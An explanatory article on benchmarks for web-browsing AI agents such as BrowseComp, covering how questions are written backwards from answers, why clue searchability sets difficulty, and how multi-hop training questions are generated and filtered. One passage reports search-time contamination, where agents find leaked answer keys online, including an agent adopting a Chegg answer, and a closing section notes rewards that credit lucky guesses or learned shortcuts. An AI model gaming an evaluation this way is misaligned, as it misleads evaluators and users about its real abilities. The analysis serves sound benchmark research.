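# Benchmarks for web-browsing AI agents that a single search cannot solve: how the questions are built and what the scores show

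## What these benchmarks test

A web-browsing agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, that can search the web, open pages and decide its next step from what it reads. Developers compare these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The questions in the benchmarks described here have short, checkable answers, usually a name, title, date or number, that a single search is not supposed to find. The best known of these benchmarks is BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI released in April 2025. Other researchers have since written Chinese and medical counterparts, collected a fixed set of web pages for BrowseComp's questions, and built similar tests from recent events.

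### One run of an agent

An agent works in a loop. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, break each turn into reasoning (the model goes over everything so far and picks what to do), an action (it sends a query, say) and an observation (text comes back). They write a whole run as

H = {q, (τ₀, a₀, o₀), (τ₁, a₁, o₁), …, (τₙ, aₙ)}

where q is the question, τ the reasoning, a the action and o the observation. The last pair has no observation because at that point the agent gives its answer. Two kinds of action do most of the work before that. A search returns a ranked list of web addresses with a snippet of text from each, and a visit opens one of those addresses and extracts what is on the page.

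Here is an invented question about an invented book and people: "Which novel has an author who once ran a ferry, a Danish translator who rowed at the Olympics, and the same name as a cargo ship that sank in the 1920s?" The question has three *clues*, or conditions that the answer must satisfy.

An agent that pastes the whole question into a search engine gets only ferry timetables and lists of seafaring novels, so it has to decide which clue to start from. Nobody keeps a list of novelists who once ran ferries, and thousands of ships sank in the 1920s, but few Olympic rowers can have gone on to translate fiction. The agent searches for those rowers and opens the third result, an obituary on a rowing club's website. The man rowed for Denmark in 1960 and later translated eleven novels, which the obituary lists. The agent then looks up the authors one at a time. The first was a schoolteacher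 all her life. The second owned a boat, but the agent finds after a query or two that it was a yacht. The fourth talks in an old newspaper interview about her nine years running a car ferry, and two of her novels are among the eleven. The agent searches for each of those two titles together with "cargo ship" and "wreck", finds one in a register of wrecks under 1924, and gives that title as its answer.

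This is a *multi-hop question* because answering it requires linking facts from several pages. Each link is one *hop*. The agent could not have written its last query at the start because it did not yet know the title, which is the basic reason one query is not enough to answer such a question.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides labelled pages for 830 of the BrowseComp questions. An *evidence document* supports at least one clue, as the obituary, the interview and the wreck register all do. A *gold document* contains the final answer, though not always word for word. If a question asks how many papers somebody has published, the person's publication list is a gold document even if the number does not appear on it. A *hard negative* looks relevant but does not support the answer, such as a profile of a different Olympic rower who wrote novels but never translated one.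 The average question has 6.1 evidence documents, 2.9 gold documents and about 76 negatives. Together, these pages form a *fixed corpus*, a frozen collection of 100,195 documents that replaces the live web in the test. The agent searches it through a *retriever*, the component that ranks documents for a query.

The software around the model, called the *scaffold*, also matters. It supplies the model's tools, instructions and limits. One limit is the *search budget*, the number of search steps or tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) that the agent may use on one question. Agents differ widely in how much they search. On the fixed corpus, GPT-4.1 made about nine or ten searches per question and GPT-5 about 22 or 23, while *DR Tulu 2* (Chen, Faria and colleagues) reports that a single run in training often takes hundreds. The model chooses each step based on the whole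 history H, which grows with every page it opens and eventually no longer fits in the model's working text. *Context management* means summarising or discarding earlier steps to make room. This can remove information the agent still needs. If a summary of the obituary had left out the eleven titles, the agent above would have had to go back for them.

The model also draws each step from a range of possible ones, so two runs on the same question may end differently. Some testers therefore run the agent four times on every question and report *pass@4*, the share of questions solved at least once, or *avg@4*, the average accuracy over the four runs. An agent that solves every question exactly once in four tries scores 100% on pass@4 but 25% on avg@4.

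*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) reports a small experiment that gives a rough idea of how much repeated searching helps. An open-source agent that writes one query, opens the top result and answers from that page got none of 60 BrowseComp questions right. A rebuilt version splits each question into sub-questions, searches for each in turn, adds new sub-questions based on what it finds, and combines the findings at the end. It got six questions right (10%). This is weak evidence for a general claim, and the rebuild also changed the instructions and the answer format, so repeated searching may not account for all of the gain. Two commercial systems, one from Anthropic and one from Google, also got none of the 60 right. Still, the single-query agent's score of zero is about what one would expect if the questions cannot be solved with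 one search.

### From single facts to BrowseComp

Question sets that ask for one fact at a time, such as the standard examples TriviaQA (2017) and Natural Questions (2019), are older and much easier to write. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes both as saturated, meaning that modern models do so well on them that the scores no longer separate one model from another. OpenAI tried to restore the difficulty in late 2024 with SimpleQA, a set of short questions that each have a single indisputable answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports using GPT-4's responses to make sure the questions were challenging.

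SimpleQA was hard when models had to answer from memory. On a cleaned-up version with 1,000 questions, the best model that Haas and colleagues tested without tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 55% right. With tools, performance was nearly perfect. The difficulty therefore lay almost entirely in remembering obscure facts, such as a minor painter's date of birth, which one search can usually find. Haas and colleagues report that only 7.3% of their questions need more than one step. SimpleQA may also soon stop being useful as a test of memory, since *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) lists it among the tests on which frontier models are approaching the maximum score.

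Answers to multi-hop questions should be harder to look up. To build *HotpotQA*, the most influential multi-hop set, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) followed hyperlinks between Wikipedia articles, showed crowd workers paragraphs from two linked articles, and asked them to write a question that needs both. They call whatever connects the two paragraphs a bridge entity; the rowing translator would be one. The set has 112,779 questions. In a sample of 100, 42% required a chain, meaning the solver must identify the bridge entity before answering the second half of the question. A smaller group asked for the one thing that has several properties, a pattern that BrowseComp later took much further.

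HotpotQA requires little searching, though. In one of its two settings, the model receives ten paragraphs, two of which matter, so it never has to write or revise a query. In the other, it has to find the right paragraphs among the openings of all Wikipedia articles, which is harder but still limits the search to a single, well-organized source. *LAKEQA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares question sets by how many documents a question needs and how many the solver has to look through, and the older sets tend to be low on at least one of these measures. HotpotQA needs two documents and MuSiQue, a multi-hop set from 2022, needs 2.4, in both cases out of ten paragraphs. OTT-QA has the solver search five million paragraphs and 400,000 tables, but its questions need fewer than two documents on average.

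Models may also have read the answers in training. Chen and colleagues point out in *BrowseComp-Plus* that HotpotQA is limited to Wikipedia, which training covers extensively. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *LastingBench* by asking the questions without their paragraphs. GPT-4o still gave exactly the reference answer 41% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 39%. With the paragraphs, GPT-4o reached 69%. The 41% is a *closed-book accuracy*, the share of questions a model answers correctly with all tools removed. Some of it will be luck, because part of HotpotQA consists of yes/no questions and choices between two named things, but guessing seems unlikely to explain most of it. On MuSiQue, which has fewer *shortcuts* (routes to the right answer that skip the search the question was meant to require), GPT-4o's closed-book accuracy was 27%. Fang and colleagues suggest this is because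 MuSiQue is newer and its questions depend more tightly on the paragraphs.

Some question writers set out to defeat search engines. Bamboogle, also from 2022, consists of questions that *SEARL* (2026) calls "Google-proof" because direct lookup fails and the solver has to combine information from distinct sources.

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) moved the task to the live web. Its 466 questions are conceptually simple but tedious to answer, and are grouped into three levels by the number of steps and tools needed. The answers are short facts that should not appear in plain text in training data. People answered 92% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. In a comparison in *MMAC-Copilot* (2024), a search engine alone scored 7.4% on the first level and zero on the other two. The best agent in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) scored about 65% on the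 public part of the set. Because GAIA is a test for general assistants, many of its questions require interpreting a spreadsheet, an image or an audio clip, so its scores reflect those skills as well as search.

BrowseComp gives an agent only a question and the open web, with no attachments. Its writers used the *inverted question*, which starts from a known answer and adds clues until only that answer fits. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research*, finding the answer can mean going through tens or even hundreds of websites. OpenAI's Deep Research agent solved about half of the questions in early 2025. Three models scored above 90% in the 2026 results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a newer model.

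### Three ways to a right answer

OpenAI wanted questions whose answers are "hard to find but easy to verify", as InfoQ quotes it. Mialon and colleagues wanted the same for GAIA and compared it to proof of work, in which a computer must do a laborious calculation whose result anyone can check at once. Finding the novel in the ferry question took a dozen or so steps and a couple of false leads, but checking it only requires looking up the author, the translator and the ship.

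The reference answers are short and easy to check so that a *judge model*, a language model that decides whether the agent's answer matches the reference, can easily grade thousands of runs. Unfortunately, this also helps an agent that starts with a good guess. If it guesses the right novel, it can confirm the three clues in about three queries without searching for Olympic rowers, and it earns the same point as an agent that searched for them.

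A correct answer may therefore come from good searching, from information the model already had in full or in part before the run began, or from a leaked answer key. The highest pass@4 on BrowseComp that *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports for a model without tools is 44.5%. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how benchmark answers leak onto the public web through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues, where an agent with a search engine can find them. Finding a test's own questions or answers on the web during the test is called *search-time contamination*. In an example from Wang and colleagues' paper on the subject, an agent partway through a medical question opens a page on the homework site Chegg, finds the answer there, and adopts it in place of its own reasoning.

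Whether an agent reached a correct answer by searching, from memory, or by finding the answer key matters to somebody choosing an agent. An agent that searches well should also be able to find a fact that appeared last week, or one too obscure for any model to have absorbed. A model that answered from memory may fail on both, and finding the answer key shows only that the key could be found. A single run can also mix memory and search. An agent might recall the novelist who ran a ferry, search for her books, and need the wreck register to choose between two titles. The final answer would be the same in every case, so telling them apart requires looking at the agent's queries and the pages it visited, or changing the test.

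## Writing a question backwards from its answer

The easier way to write the ferry question is to start with the novel, read about its author and translator, and turn some of what comes up into clues. A writer who made up the three clues first would have to do the agent's search before the question had an answer, and would probably find that no novel fits all three.

OpenAI's writers started from the answer when they wrote questions for BrowseComp. According to Allabadi and colleagues, each writer first chose an object, such as a person, place or thing, and then chose properties that only this object has in combination. InfoQ reports that the writers typically combined characteristics that each leave a large space to search. They then tested the questions on search engines, other people and the models of the time, and revised any that were too easy.

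### From a fact to a question

In an invented example, the question writer first picks the answer, a 2009 scientific paper on how barnacles settle on mooring ropes. Few people have read it, and its title will not change. Next, the writer lists everything available online about the paper, including its journal and date, where its authors studied and did their fieldwork, whom they thank and what else they have written.

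Much of this list can't be used in a question, because a single search for "barnacle" and "mooring rope", or for the first author's name, would find the article. The writer keeps the attributes that each fit many papers and makes the names and dates in them less specific. The counts below are invented too.

| What the writer found | What the question says | Papers that fit |
|---|---|---|
| A marine biology article from 2009 | A marine biology paper from 2004 to 2013 | 60,000 |
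| The first author graduated in Porto | The first author took a first degree in Portugal | 1,200 (1 in 50) |
| Fieldwork on a named island | Fieldwork on an island with fewer than 500 inhabitants | 1,000 (1 in 60) |
| Thanks to a named fishing cooperative | The paper thanks a fishing cooperative | 1,500 (1 in 40) |
| The third author wrote a detective novel | One of the authors has also published a novel | 1,200 (1 in 50) |

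The first row sets the field of candidates, and the other four are the clues. The writer adds clues until only one paper should be left. If the clues are independent of each other, the number of other papers that fit all four by chance is about

60,000 × 1/50 × 1/60 × 1/40 × 1/50 = 0.01

Without the clue about the novel, the expected number of other correct answers would be 0.5, which means a roughly 40% chance that at least one exists. But real clues are rarely independent. Biologists on a tiny island probably rely on the local fishermen, and if half of the island papers thank a cooperative, the expected number of other correct answers rises from 0.01 to 0.2.

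Nobody knows these shares for a real question. The writer knows that one paper fits the clues because the clues came from it. To be sure that no other paper fits, the writer would have to do the search that the question is supposed to make impractical. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark*, OpenAI encouraged its writers to combine several criteria for this reason. It still dropped about 21 of its original 1,287 questions because their reference answers were ambiguous or wrong.

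### How the clues set the cost of a search

An agent that cannot search for any of the four clues directly would have to go through the 60,000 papers one at a time. Most papers fail the first clue it checks, so it would spend only two minutes on each, or 2,000 hours in total. Checking one proposed paper against all four clues takes about eight minutes, so the full search would take about 15,000 times as long as a check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei, BrowseComp's first author, uses the benchmark as an example of this gap.

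The agent will usually find the paper before it has checked every candidate. Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox*, give the expected position of a single match among N unordered candidates as (N + 1)/2, which here would take about 1,000 hours to reach. If the agent can check only T candidates, its chance of success is T/N, or 0.5% when T is 300.

The question would be easier to answer if it specified a first author who worked at a Portuguese university when the paper came out, instead of one with a Portuguese degree. If this is also true of 1 paper in 50, the question is exactly as specific as before. But literature databases let users filter by the country of an author's institution, while few if any record where authors took their first degrees. One query would therefore narrow the search to 1,200 papers, which would take 40 hours to check. The agent that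 can check 300 papers would have a 25% chance of finding the right one.

In general,

search time = N × s × t

where t is the time it takes to check one candidate and s is the share of candidates left once the agent has used every clue that a search tool can handle. The clues that no tool can handle do not appear in the formula. They help determine which paper is correct, but they do nothing to shorten the pile. The most searchable clue therefore sets the difficulty, however obscure the others are. If two clues are searchable, the effect multiplies. A database that also covered acknowledgements would leave 30 papers and an hour's work.

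A writer can easily get this wrong, because a clue may be searchable through something other than papers. A magazine article about marine biologists who write novels would narrow the candidates much as the database filter does, just as the list of Olympic rowers did in the ferry question. Search engines also rank partial matches, so a query that combines the island with the cooperative might bring up the right paper even though neither clue is much use alone.

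Adding a clue makes a question harder only when it lets the writer make another clue vaguer or remove it. According to the *LAKEQA* paper by Wang and colleagues, BrowseComp's writers added criteria when another person found the answer within ten minutes. But if the old clues already pointed to a single paper, an agent can ignore the new clue and solve the old question. If the new clue is searchable, the question becomes easier.

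Wu and colleagues take this argument further with the example of a ballad by a particular singer from a particular year, over four minutes long and with a piano. An agent doesn't have to go through the singer's whole catalogue to find it, because a search engine's index has already sorted songs by most of these properties. Wu and colleagues also think the number of hops is a poor guide to difficulty. Finding the profession of the grandfather of the husband of the first woman to win a Nobel Prize takes at least four steps, but each step has only one or a few possible results. Extra hops mainly give the agent more chances to make a mistake. At 90% accuracy per step, it gets five steps in a row right 59% of the time.

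They conclude that BrowseComp often measures how well an agent writes queries, since a precise query lets the search engine go through the candidates. This seems right, but it is a less serious criticism than it sounds, because a person who needs the barnacle paper would be glad to have an agent that thought of using the database filter.

Their own benchmark, VERITAS, gives the agent a hash as a clue, which no search engine can handle. A hash function turns a text into a random-looking string of characters that cannot practically be turned back into the text. The agent has to find which item from a given source produces the string, for instance which of the models Google has published on the site Hugging Face. It can only list the items and test each one. On the hardest level, which nests seven such tasks, GPT-5 solved 20% of the questions in at least one of four attempts, and Gemini 3 Pro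 solved 6.7%. The test measures persistence in working through a long list, but people rarely search for things by their hash.

In practice, the gap between finding and checking is much smaller than 15,000 to 1. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) counted how often three open models called their search tool on BrowseComp questions. GLM-4.5 averaged 75.3 calls to come up with an answer and 18.0 to check one. The other two models made two to three times as many calls to come up with an answer as to check one. Agents presumably look for the searchable clue instead of going through every candidate, which would explain part of the difference. They also often stop before finding the correct answer. GLM-4.5 got 19% of the questions right in a single run, and 27% when the scaffold made it keep searching after its first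 answer. Most of its searches therefore ended in a wrong answer, and finding all the correct answers might have taken far more than 75 calls per question.

### What writers have to choose

*Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) lists the attributes that BrowseComp-style questions tend to use, including birth and death years, occupations, nationalities, awards, genres, institutions and places. Encyclopedias record these attributes, which makes them easy for a question writer to find but also easy to search. The same paper identifies 232 BrowseComp questions, or 18%, whose answers English Wikipedia alone can fully support. In *HyperBrowseComp*, Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues (2026) call BrowseComp's questions trivia-like and expect models to answer more of them from memory as they absorb more facts.

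For their own 423 questions, Aji and colleagues looked for evidence in material that search engines index badly, such as one moment in a video or a page of a scanned book. About 64% of the questions need something other than text. The drawback is that an agent can search well and still fail because it cannot follow a video. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a Korean counterpart, excludes non-textual, private and paid sources.

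Writers can also arrange the clues in different ways. Lee and colleagues require at least four steps or clues per question. In 140 of their 300 hand-written questions, each clue describes the answer independently, as in the barnacle example. In the other 160, the solver must find one thing before looking for the next. Many questions mix the two. Zeng and colleagues quote a BrowseComp question that asks for a video game, but most of its clues describe other games in the same series, so the solver has to identify the series and then pick the right title. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), a machine-made set, represents questions as graphs of the reasoning they require. BrowseComp's graphs have 8.85 nodes on average, which gives a rough idea of the scale.

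Deciding how far to blur the clues is harder. If marine biologists published about 6,000 papers a year, changing "2009" to a ten-year range increases the papers to search from about 6,000 to 60,000, but it also multiplies the expected number of rival answers by ten. The writer can rule out rivals by adding another clue, but each clue also gives the agent a hint about where to look, which is a common objection to these questions. Aji and colleagues therefore use what they call fingerprints, details that settle which answer is correct but don't help the agent find it. If several books fit a question, the writer might add that the right one contains exactly 13 illustrations of cats. A search engine is unlikely to find a book from that detail, but anyone with the book open can count the illustrations. A fingerprint serves roughly the same purpose as a hash in VERITAS, but it is still a fact about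 the book. The agent needs the whole book to check it, so some failures will come from being unable to get a copy.

People should also be able to check a blurred clue. Two people will agree on whether an island has fewer than 500 inhabitants, but may disagree on whether it is small.

OpenAI largely let its writers choose their topics and encouraged them to write about what they knew. Weights & Biases reports that the range of topics came from the writers' personal interests. OpenAI did not plan the mix of topics, and had a language model sort the questions into categories afterwards. *GISA* (2026), which borrows BrowseComp's categories, lists them as TV shows and movies, science and technology, art, history, sports, music, video games, geography, politics, and other.

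When people choose freely, they seem to write a lot about entertainment, which accounts for 36% of the hand-written questions in K-BrowseComp. When Lee and colleagues had software write another 100 questions, that share fell to 9%, while science, IT and academia rose from 7% to 33%. The software started from different pages and its questions had to pass different filters, so the writers' tastes are only one possible reason for the difference. Another may be that films and albums come with cast lists, credits and track numbers, which supply many small facts that never change. An agent's overall score may therefore not show how well it would do legal or medical research.

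Writers have the least freedom over the form of the answer. It must be short so that it is easy to grade, and there must be only one because nobody can be sure that a longer list is complete. Wu and colleagues describe asking whether a certain virtual singer had ever hosted a radio show and, if so, which one had the most episodes. One person found no show, another found a short series, and a later, more systematic search found several longer ones. An agent that found the longer series would have lost points if graded against either of the first two answers.

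The answer also has to stay correct, because people may run the test for years. "How many papers has she published?" needs a cut-off date, for example. The clues must stay true as well, or the question may be left with no answer. *LiveBrowseComp* builds questions from recent events and requires at least one clue from the past 90 days, but the answers can still be stable because the questions ask about things that have already happened.

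A less obvious drawback of short, checkable answers is that they may make a benchmark's questions easier to train AI on. Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The fast rise in BrowseComp's scores fits this argument.

### BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese counterpart

*BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025) applied the inverted method to the Chinese web in April 2025, the same month BrowseComp came out. Zhou, Leon and colleagues wrote their questions in Chinese instead of translating OpenAI's, because many translated questions sound unnatural and do not work as searches, while others turn into simple keyword matches. The sources also differ. An English question about a film can rely on Wikipedia and IMDb, but the Chinese web has no close equivalent to some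 of these sites and spreads its information over many platforms that name things inconsistently. A question that is hard in one language may therefore be trivial or nearly impossible in another. Lee and colleagues and Aji and colleagues later wrote their questions from scratch in each language too.

Ten people with master's or doctoral degrees wrote the questions. Each chose at least five of 11 topics and looked for facts that were specific and verifiable but not common knowledge. They then built each question by combining conditions of time, place, category or description, usually at least two kinds, and recorded at least one authoritative source. This produced 480 questions. Zhou and colleagues removed 76 because another writer could answer them within ten minutes, and 115 more because a second answer fitted, which left 289.

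The 115 questions are over a quarter of the 404 that had passed the first check, even though experienced writers had tried to make each answer unique. The questions may have had too few clues. Most are 60 to 90 Chinese characters long, which leaves room for perhaps three or four. One of the two sample questions in the paper also has an unstable clue about the home town of an actress's current husband, which could stop being true if she remarried.

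Film and television is the largest topic, at 15.6%, followed by art (13.8%) and geography (12.8%). Policy and law make up 3.5% (about ten questions) and academic papers 2.4% (about seven), which is far too few for a separate score on either topic to mean much.

When the benchmark launched, OpenAI's Deep Research scored highest, with 42.9%. OpenAI's o1 came second with 29.1%, without web access. Doubao's deep search mode got 26.0% and Perplexity 22.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 23.2% from memory but 7.6% in DeepSeek's search product. Zhou and colleagues suspect that unreliable pages overrode what the model already knew, and they note that the product searched only once per question.

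These closed-book scores point to a weakness in how the writers chose their facts. The writers looked for facts that are obscure to people and hard to find with a search engine, but a model trained on much of the web may be able to supply them without searching. To rule this out, a writer has to test the finished question on models without tools.

The launch results are now largely outdated. By October 2025, Zeng and colleagues had reached 49.0% with GLM-4.5 by running it many times and having a second agent check the answers. LLM Stats' public leaderboard, *BrowseComp-zh*, lists 70.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the highest score among its 13 models.

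## Building chains of linked facts by machine

Software can make tens of thousands of questions for about a cent each by following links from page to page and turning each route into a question. By comparison, ten people wrote BrowseComp-ZH, which has 289 questions. Developers use most machine-made questions to train agents rather than test them, so they also affect what a high score on a hand-written test like BrowseComp means.

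### From a walk to a question

The software works on a graph, in which the nodes are entities (people, companies, buildings) and the edges are relations between them. Wikipedia is close to being such a graph already because its articles link to each other. The software picks a node, follows a link, records the fact behind the link, and repeats. *Search-RSI* (2026), which trains agents that also search with images, writes the resulting path as

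e₀ –r₁→ e₁ –r₂→ … –rₕ→ eₕ

where each e is an entity, each r is a relation and h is the number of hops. The question starts from e₀ and asks for eₕ.

Here is an invented walk with four hops that starts at a lighthouse and ends at a rowing club.

| Hop | Fact the software records | What the question says |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Brandt glassworks made the lens of Vessmark Lighthouse | A glassworks made the lens of a lighthouse on a Baltic island |
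| 2 | Ida Brandt founded the glassworks in 1887 | A woman founded it in the late nineteenth century |
| 3 | The composer Emil Rask was her nephew | Her nephew wrote music |
| 4 | Rask wrote the anthem of Ellevik Rowing Club | He wrote the anthem of a sports club |

A language model then joins the facts into a question. Using the middle column, it would write "Which rowing club has an anthem by the nephew of the woman who founded the glassworks that made the lens of Vessmark Lighthouse?" Answering this takes four searches, but they are easy because the question names the starting point and each answer supplies the next query. A question built from the right-hand column gives the agent no name to search for, so the agent has to decide where to begin.

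Blurring the details can let a second answer fit the question, just as it can when a person writes it. The software records only the links it followed, so it can miss, for example, another woman whose glassworks supplied another Baltic lighthouse.

### Three ways to give the question a shape

A plain walk through linked facts always produces a chain. Three methods from 2025 are meant to produce less linear structures. WebSailor uses whatever shapes occur in a graph, WebShaper sets the logic of the question before collecting the facts, and InfoSeek builds a tree starting from the answer.

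*WebSailor* (Li, Zhang and Yin, 2025) starts from a rare entity in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Its software looks the entity up with the same search and visit tools that an agent uses, extracts related entities from the pages, and adds them to a graph. It then continues from one of the new entities or, with some probability, goes back to an earlier one and looks for something else connected to it. It stops when the graph has a set number of edges. Going back repeatedly creates many overlapping routes through the graph. For example, the software might return to the lighthouse and find that one of the keepers rowed for the club in Ellevik.

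The software next samples a part of the graph, writes a question and answer from it, and blurs the details. An exact date becomes "in the early 2010s", a founder's name becomes an initial, and a number becomes "a market share of less than 1%". A single graph can supply many questions because the number of possible parts grows much faster than the graph. Li and colleagues report that people could not solve these questions within two hours, and that OpenAI's o3 needed up to 40 tool calls for some. Their follow-up, *WebSailor-V2* (2025), ensures that the sampled parts differ in structure, and argues that blurring trains only some of the skills a web agent needs. *RAGShaper* (2026) adds misleading material to its tree of facts before it chooses which paths to ask about.

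Tao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *WebShaper*, think that collecting first and writing later leaves too much to the language model, which may misread the graph and write a question that does not match its answer. They define a question as a series of operations on sets. The basic unit is

R(V) = {u : (u, v) ∈ R or (v, u) ∈ R for some v in V}

which means everything that stands in relation R to some member of V. If R is "wrote the anthem of" and V contains only Emil Rask, then R(V) is the set of clubs whose anthems he wrote. Two conditions together give the intersection of two such sets. A condition with several allowed values gives a union, so "founded between 1870 and 1899" is the union of the sets for the thirty separate years. In these terms, adding a clue is an intersection, which shrinks the set of possible answers, and blurring a clue is a union, which enlarges it. V can also be the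 result of another operation, and this is how hops enter:

T = R_anthem(R_nephew(R_founder({Brandt glassworks})))

The definition ignores direction, which is a weakness for some relations. With "taught", R(V) mixes a person's teachers with their pupils.

WebShaper starts with a simple question, such as "Which rowing club has an anthem by Emil Rask?" An agent called the Expander looks up facts about Rask and replaces his name with a smaller question whose answer is Rask, perhaps about a composer who studied in Leipzig and whose aunt founded the Brandt glassworks. In the next round, it replaces Leipzig and the glassworks in the same way. Each round adds a layer to the question without changing its answer.

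Tao and colleagues work in layers to avoid redundant facts and shortcuts. A redundant fact connects two names already in the question, such as "Leipzig is in Saxony", so it makes the question longer without adding a step. A shortcut lets an agent skip steps. If the question also mentioned that the club's boathouse used to be a brewery, an agent could search for that and never need to identify the composer or his aunt. With layers, the names left in the question are always at the far end of a chain. This is stricter than necessary, because a clue about the answer itself is a shortcut only if a search tool can use it.

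*Open Data Synthesis For Deep Research* (Xia, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes InfoSeek, a method that builds a tree of linked facts with the answer at the root. A planner chooses each step, and a browser reads the relevant page and carries out the step. The browser can make the tree deeper by following a hyperlink from one entity to another, as from the club to its composer. It can also blur an entity by attaching several claims that identify it only in combination, such as describing Rask as a bassoonist, born in the 1870s, who studied in Leipzig. When the tree is large enough and every entity has enough claims, the planner writes the question.

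Xia and colleagues worry about questions with so few constraints that they have several answers, and about questions in which one claim is enough to identify the answer. To prevent the second problem, they require that the set of entities fitting one claim not contain the set fitting another. This rules out a claim that fits only Rask, because the set for every other true claim about him would contain {Rask}. But two claims may still identify him without the third, and the browser can only estimate who else fits a claim.

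Their formula for a nested question is

H(x) = S(c₁) ∩ … ∩ S(cₖ) ∩ H(y₁) ∩ … ∩ H(yₘ)

where S(c) is the set of entities that meet condition c, and H(y) is the answer to the sub-question y. Taken literally, this fails for the rowing club, because no club is also a composer and the intersection is empty. The formula needs the relation between the two, as in R_anthem(H(y)), which WebShaper's notation provides.

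### What the filters remove

Xia and colleagues first had Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized open model, answer the questions without tools, and removed the 2% it got right. They then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the pages behind each question, mixed with irrelevant ones, and removed any question that the model got wrong, could not solve, or found several possible answers to. The finished set has 52,138 questions and cost $571.80 to make. The second filter shows that the answer follows from those pages, but it would miss a second club that fits the question and appears on none of them.

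WebShaper's simple starting questions come from random walks through Wikipedia. Tao and colleagues kept a question if an agent answered it correctly in at least one of five runs, which left 18,000. During expansion, one check rejects any smaller question that a language model can answer from memory. Another confirms that the replaced name is the right type, but not that it is the answer. Any composer would therefore pass this check in place of Emil Rask, and a mistake in one layer could carry over to the next. Finally, an agent tries each expanded question five times, and Tao and colleagues keep the 5,000 correct runs. This probably removes many broken questions, but it also removes good ones that were too hard for the agent. Xia and colleagues list only 500 questions in WebShaper's public set.

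WebSailor's filters also apply mainly to the runs. Li and colleagues kept only runs that reached the reference answer, fitted within 32,000 tokens, and used more than five tool calls. A little over 2,000 examples were enough for the first stage of training. The researchers acknowledge that their questions do not always have a unique answer, but maintain that the reference answer always satisfies the clues. The second claim is hard to believe because one of their two sample questions asks for a piece of music closely associated with a South American capital, and its reference answer is the name of a street in Paris.

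Such mistakes do less harm in training than in a test. A wrong reference answer is one bad lesson among thousands, whereas in a test it takes a point from every agent that gets the question right. Training also calls for a different level of difficulty. In the second stage, WebSailor uses *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a question several times and training makes its better attempts more likely. It scores attempt i relative to the other attempts at the same question:

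Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Here R is the reward, which depends mostly on whether the answer is correct. If all the attempts earn the same reward, none is better than the average, so the model has nothing to learn from them. Before training, Li and colleagues therefore drop questions that the model gets right in all eight attempts. During training, they also skip questions on which all attempts succeed or all fail. A test, by contrast, can keep a question that no agent has solved, as long as someone has checked the answer.

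### Why the number of hops is a poor measure

Software that links facts into a question can record the exact number of hops, which makes hop count a convenient label for difficulty. The usual argument is that errors compound, so an agent with 90% accuracy per hop has only a 59% chance of completing five hops. This calculation assumes that the agent must take every hop, gets one try at each, and is equally likely to succeed on a hop whether or not it succeeds on the others.

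Agents can often skip hops. The rowing club's website may have a page about its anthem's history that mentions the composer, his aunt's glassworks and the lighthouse lens. One search for club anthems and glassworks could find it. If the agent has a 90% chance of finding and understanding that page, it has a 90% chance of answering the whole question, compared with 66% for four separate hops at 90% each. The software never visited the club's website, so it would still label this a four-hop question.

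Agents can also try again. An agent can often detect a mistake one step later, for instance when the composer it found never wrote an anthem. If the agent notices every failure and gets a second, independent try, its success rate per hop rises to 1 − 0.1², or 99%, and it completes five hops 95% of the time. In practice, the second try is rarely independent of the first. For example, rewording the query will not help if the search engine has not indexed the page that names the glassworks' founder.

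Questions also differ from one another. Suppose an agent succeeds on 99% of hops in half of the questions and on 81% in the other half. The average is still 90%, but the agent solves

(0.99⁵ + 0.81⁵) / 2 = 65%

of the five-hop questions. The hops within one question differ just as much. Finding Ida Brandt's nephews means looking through one family, while finding the right lighthouse could mean looking through every island in the Baltic.

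Xia and colleagues found that larger trees make harder questions, but the effect is small. Without search, Qwen2.5-72B failed on 88.1% of the questions with three entities and 94.1% of those with seven or more. The group with seven or more has only 269 questions, so the margin of error on its figure is nearly three points. Questions with five entities were slightly easier than those with four. Because the model could not search, the experiment measures what it remembers, which may have little to do with how hard the answers are to find by searching.

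The number of tool calls an agent makes is probably a better guide, although it depends on the agent. Li and colleagues compared WebSailor's questions with those of WebDancer, an earlier training set. More than half of the successful runs on WebDancer's questions used only two tool calls, and almost none used more than ten. Many runs on WebSailor's questions used more than five and some used more than twenty, which is close to the pattern for BrowseComp. With browsing tools, o4-mini answered 90.2% of WebDancer's questions, 47.3% of WebSailor's and 26.3% of BrowseComp's. Part of the drop from WebDancer to WebSailor must come from questions with several valid answers, which look hard because an agent is marked wrong if it finds a valid answer other than the expected one.

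### Training on questions like the test's

An agent that practises on thousands of these questions may get better at searching. It may also learn how such questions work: every clue is true and relevant, there is exactly one short answer, and it helps to look for the rarest clue first. The reward does not distinguish between these two kinds of learning. InfoSeek gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer in the correct format and 0 otherwise, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful search. Xia and colleagues did have another model look for shortcuts in the recorded runs they used in the first stage of training.

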